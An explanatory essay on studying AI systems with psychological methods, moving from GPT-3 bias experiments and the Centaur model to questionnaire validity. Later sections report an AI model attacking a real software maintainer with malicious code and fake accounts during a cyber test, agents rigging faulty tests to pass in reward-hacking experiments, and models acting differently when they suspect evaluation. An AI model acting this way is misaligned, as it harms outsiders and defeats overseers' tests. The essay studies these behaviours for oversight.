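Human-like motives would be easier to study, but not necessarily safe. Training on bad advice produces recognisably human characters, many of them villains. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI to show familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. Auditors could look for these traits inside a network because human writing contains so many examples of them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, auditors won't have such examples to guide them. Carlsmith's proposal could succeed in either case, but it depends on how an AI behaves when it first has a real opportunity to take power, which nobody can safely test.

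## Psychological tests and observations of AI behaviour

Researchers can't safely test an AI system by giving it a real chance to take power, but they can observe how it behaves when less is at stake. Psychologists have studied people this way for more than a century, mostly without being able to examine their brains directly. Researchers can use these methods without accepting the persona selection model or any other theory of what a language model is.

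### Human experiments for machines

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, a series of experiments from cognitive psychology. Some were vignettes, which are short descriptions followed by a question. In a well-known vignette, Linda is an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about discrimination. Many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

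Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 solved some difficult vignettes, but its answers depended heavily on how they presented the vignettes. They therefore added tasks that didn't rely on a story. GPT-3 showed signs of planning with a model of the task but failed completely at causal reasoning. A psychologist who found this planning ability in an adult would probably expect some ability to reason about causes too, so even a correct result about a language model can lead to a wrong guess about its other abilities.

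With famous vignettes such as the Linda problem, a model may also reproduce the usual mistake or the correct answer from its training text, because many textbooks print both. Researchers can reduce this risk by writing new versions, but then they can no longer compare the results directly with decades of human data.

*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) covers five more effects, four of which appeared in GPT-3. One was the SNARC effect, in which people tend to respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right. A common explanation is that they picture numbers on a line running from left to right. The experimenters had to devise a text version of the test for GPT-3. It isn't clear what the result means, since a model could learn such an association from human writing without picturing anything. GPT-3 did not show the fifth effect, anchoring,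 which is the bias behind the experiment with social security numbers, so it can't be assumed to share human biases in general.

### A model trained to choose as people do

Binz, Schulz and a large team later fine-tuned a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, to imitate the participants in psychology experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people, and trained the model to predict each choice from what came before it. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) describes the result, and a version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

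Researchers usually score a model that predicts people's choices by −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better. Guessing between two options scores 0.69 per choice, while giving the actual choice a probability of 70 per cent scores 0.36. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than existing psychological models did, including models designed for particular experiments. It also worked with new cover stories, altered tasks and some unfamiliar subjects.

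Binz and colleagues consider Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical objections, particularly to treating successful imitation of behaviour as a sign that the model works as the mind does. A tide table predicts high water very well but doesn't explain how gravity causes it. Memory is one area where the model and the mind are likely to differ. A language model can often repeat a list of 200 digits because the list is still in its input, whereas most people lose track after about seven. Unless Centaur learns this limit from its training data, it will overestimate people's performance on any task where the limit matters.

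A designer who only wants to predict choices in familiar kinds of experiment can ignore the objection. It matters more for oversight, where the designer must predict the choices of people who might be listening to an AI more persuasive than anyone in the 160 experiments.

Centaur also doesn't solve the problem of inferring what people want. It is an estimate of what Armstrong and Mindermann call the policy π, and their theorem applies even to an observer who knows π perfectly. Training it on ten million more human choices would improve the estimate but still wouldn't separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

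### What a questionnaire measures

Many researchers also give language models personality questionnaires. A typical one lists statements such as "I keep my promises", and the respondent rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A test has construct validity if its total score measures the trait it is meant to measure, such as honesty. Psychologists look for evidence of this outside the test, such as whether people who score high on honesty return lost wallets or whether their friends describe them as honest.

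A test can give consistent results without being valid. Suppose a model rates both "I keep my promises" and "I break promises when it suits me" at 4 on a five-point agreement scale. The scorer reverses the second rating from 4 to 2, so the average is 3. The model will consistently appear moderately honest, but the ratings show only that it tends to agree with statements. Questionnaires include reversed statements to expose this tendency in people, but a researcher who publishes only the average will miss it.

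Other assumptions that are reasonable for people may also fail.

| What a tester can usually assume about a person | Why it may not hold for a language model |
|---|---|
| They remember how they have behaved | The model usually has no record of its earlier conversations |
| One trait lies behind their answers to similar statements | Similar sentences may simply lead to similar answers |
| They haven't studied the scoring key | The test and the key may both be in the training text |
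| They are the same person in the next room | A new instruction can produce a different persona |
| Lying on the test takes some effort | Post-training rewards answers that people like to read |

Questionnaires may still be useful for models. If scores on an honesty test predicted how often dozens of models deceived their users in separate experiments, the test would be a valid predictor of deception, whatever produced the answers. But the evidence from people doesn't carry over to models, so researchers have to establish validity by comparing models' answers with their behaviour.

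### A model's answers and its actions

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a simulated network with internet access enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reported in a post about the investigation that no harm resulted.

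During the incident, the model described the maintainer as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. They took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation for up to 50 turns or asked it about the situation.

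After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in each of 25 runs, which is good evidence that the true rate was above roughly 89 per cent. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 31 per cent.

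If the researchers had only interviewed the model, they would have concluded that the extra information had worked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed a similar gap between answers and actions. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, they found a clear gap in only three. Two questions that seem to measure the same knowledge gave different results, a typical problem of construct validity.

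People's stated attitudes also often fail to predict their actions. Järviniemi and colleagues borrowed a psychological term, "motivated reasoning", for how Mythos 5 concluded that its target was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. One was that the maintainer must be artificial because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also produced more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded whatever reasoning let the model finish its tasks, but they had no access to the training data that might confirm this.

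### Chimpanzees and scheming

Terms like "motivated reasoning" are open to a criticism that other researchers at UK AISI had made a year earlier. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes.

One of the apes, a chimpanzee called Washoe, signed "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, as enthusiasts thought, or she may have named the water and the bird in front of her one after the other. To tell which, researchers would have had to show her swans on dry land and count how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied what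 a teacher had just signed.

Summerfield and colleagues found the same faults in research on AI scheming as in earlier ape-language research. Researchers relied too much on anecdotes and description, attributed human traits too readily, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. A striking transcript from one model is an anecdote if nobody has run the same scenario without the supposed motive, much like the report that the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Writing that "the model wanted to avoid being shut down" then makes one possible explanation sound like an observation.

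An anecdote is poor evidence of how often something happens, but one well-documented case is enough to show that it can happen, which safety engineers need to know. Words like "want" can also be a convenient way to predict behaviour, as when a chess player says that a program wants to exchange queens. Researchers can also turn an anecdote into an experiment by restarting a model from exactly the same point hundreds of times, which nobody could do with the chimpanzee Washoe.

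Järviniemi and colleagues studied the July incident by varying the information, comparing several models and counting the results. They then built 100 new scenarios and found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5.5. These findings don't depend on the phrase "motivated reasoning", which adds a hypothesis about the cause. Somebody with access to the training process could test that hypothesis.

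### How cheating spreads among AI agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid applied the methods of experimental social psychology more strictly. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents and preregistered each one, recording the design, sample size, analysis and predictions beforehand so that he couldn't choose the most favourable analysis afterwards.

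Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. A program flagged suspicious code, and AI readers who didn't know which condition it came from checked each case. In team conditions, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used in the first 14 experiments.

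| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with nothing in the record yet | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, after review by an AI that rejected nearly all cheats | 34% |

The rise in cheating from 7 to 33 per cent was caused by a sentence in the team instructions, not by working in a team. The sentence explained that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the instructions for teams, only 4 of 68 did. The early ape studies lacked this kind of control, and an anecdotal report might have attributed the rise to teamwork.

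Across ten comparisons, seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 119. If 4 per cent of agents would otherwise cheat (odds of 4 to 96), about 83 per cent would cheat after seeing one.

Vaid based his main prediction on research showing that people break rules more readily when they see others do so and get approval for it. He therefore expected the word "accepted" to affect how often agents copied the cheat. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, although the agents could still see the same code. Human social psychology suggested the right experiment, but it explains only part of the result, because copying remained common after the approval was withdrawn. The record also showed agents a method that worked, and language models readily adopt solutions they see in their input.

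The theory's prediction about warnings was more accurate. Vaid predicted that a warning from an honest teammate would help least once the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when the record marked it as accepted.

In another experiment, Vaid connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. It is less certain that the habit lasts. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 per cent cheated. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second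 problem.

The number of agents makes the study look somewhat broader than it is. Vaid counted each agent once per round, and nearly half of the total came from 12 networks, whose members influenced one another. About 80 per cent of the agents used the same model, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results also differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

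Requiring a proof that the code was correct for every input could have prevented some of this cheating, because an agent couldn't then have passed by handling one input specially. But the test in these experiments was wrong. A formal specification with the same error would reject every correct program and accept only programs that reproduced the error, so agents would have the same reason to cheat.

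### When a model suspects a test

Psychologists often conceal the purpose of an experiment because participants who guess it may change their behaviour. Concealment is becoming difficult with AI. In December 2026, UK AISI reported on its tests of recent models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 per cent of the runs in one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

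A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If a model suspects a test in a share q of runs, behaves badly in a share a of those, and behaves badly in a share u of the others, then:

measured rate of bad behaviour = q × a + (1 − q) × u.

Suppose q is 96 per cent and a is zero, meaning the model always behaves well when it suspects a test. A measured rate of 2 per cent would then mean that u is 50 per cent. Suspicion also weakens the evidence from a perfect record. If a model behaved well in 1,000 runs without suspecting a test, testers could be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of bad behaviour was below about 0.3 per cent. If it suspected a test in all but 40 of the 1,000 runs, they could be 95 per cent confident only that u was below about 7 per cent.

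These are worst cases, because a model that suspects a test might behave exactly as it otherwise would. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema distinguishes a model's ability to notice a test from the consistency of its behaviour. Only the second affects whether people can trust the results. Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of how the choices had changed, so readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse.

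The same uncertainty affects the good results in the investigation of the July incident. Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Bad behaviour is easier to interpret, and they recommend treating it as important evidence even if the model calls its surroundings simulated, because Mythos 5 had used the same description while attacking a real person.

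Psychologists sometimes ask participants after an experiment what they thought it was about, and Järviniemi and colleagues did the same with Mythos 5. The model had raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its written reasoning, but it identified one in 45 per cent of its answers when asked. The question may have suggested the idea in some cases, or the model may have had information that it never wrote down. Unlike with people, researchers can also use steering to suppress the internal signs of suspicion and see whether the behaviour changes. Steering can have other effects, so they would also need to steer with unrelated features for comparison.

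A proof would avoid the problem that a system may behave differently when it suspects a test, because the proof would hold for every input it covered. Nobody has such a proof for a large language model, or a formal specification of what counts as an attack on an uninvolved person.

Engineers could more realistically prove a property of the software around the model, for example that no sequence of the model's outputs can send data outside the test network. Such a proof would have protected the maintainer in July, whatever the model's motives, unless the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. AISI now holds that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves. But people want AI agents to write to strangers, install software and contribute to other people's projects, and an agent can't do those jobs from inside a sealed network.
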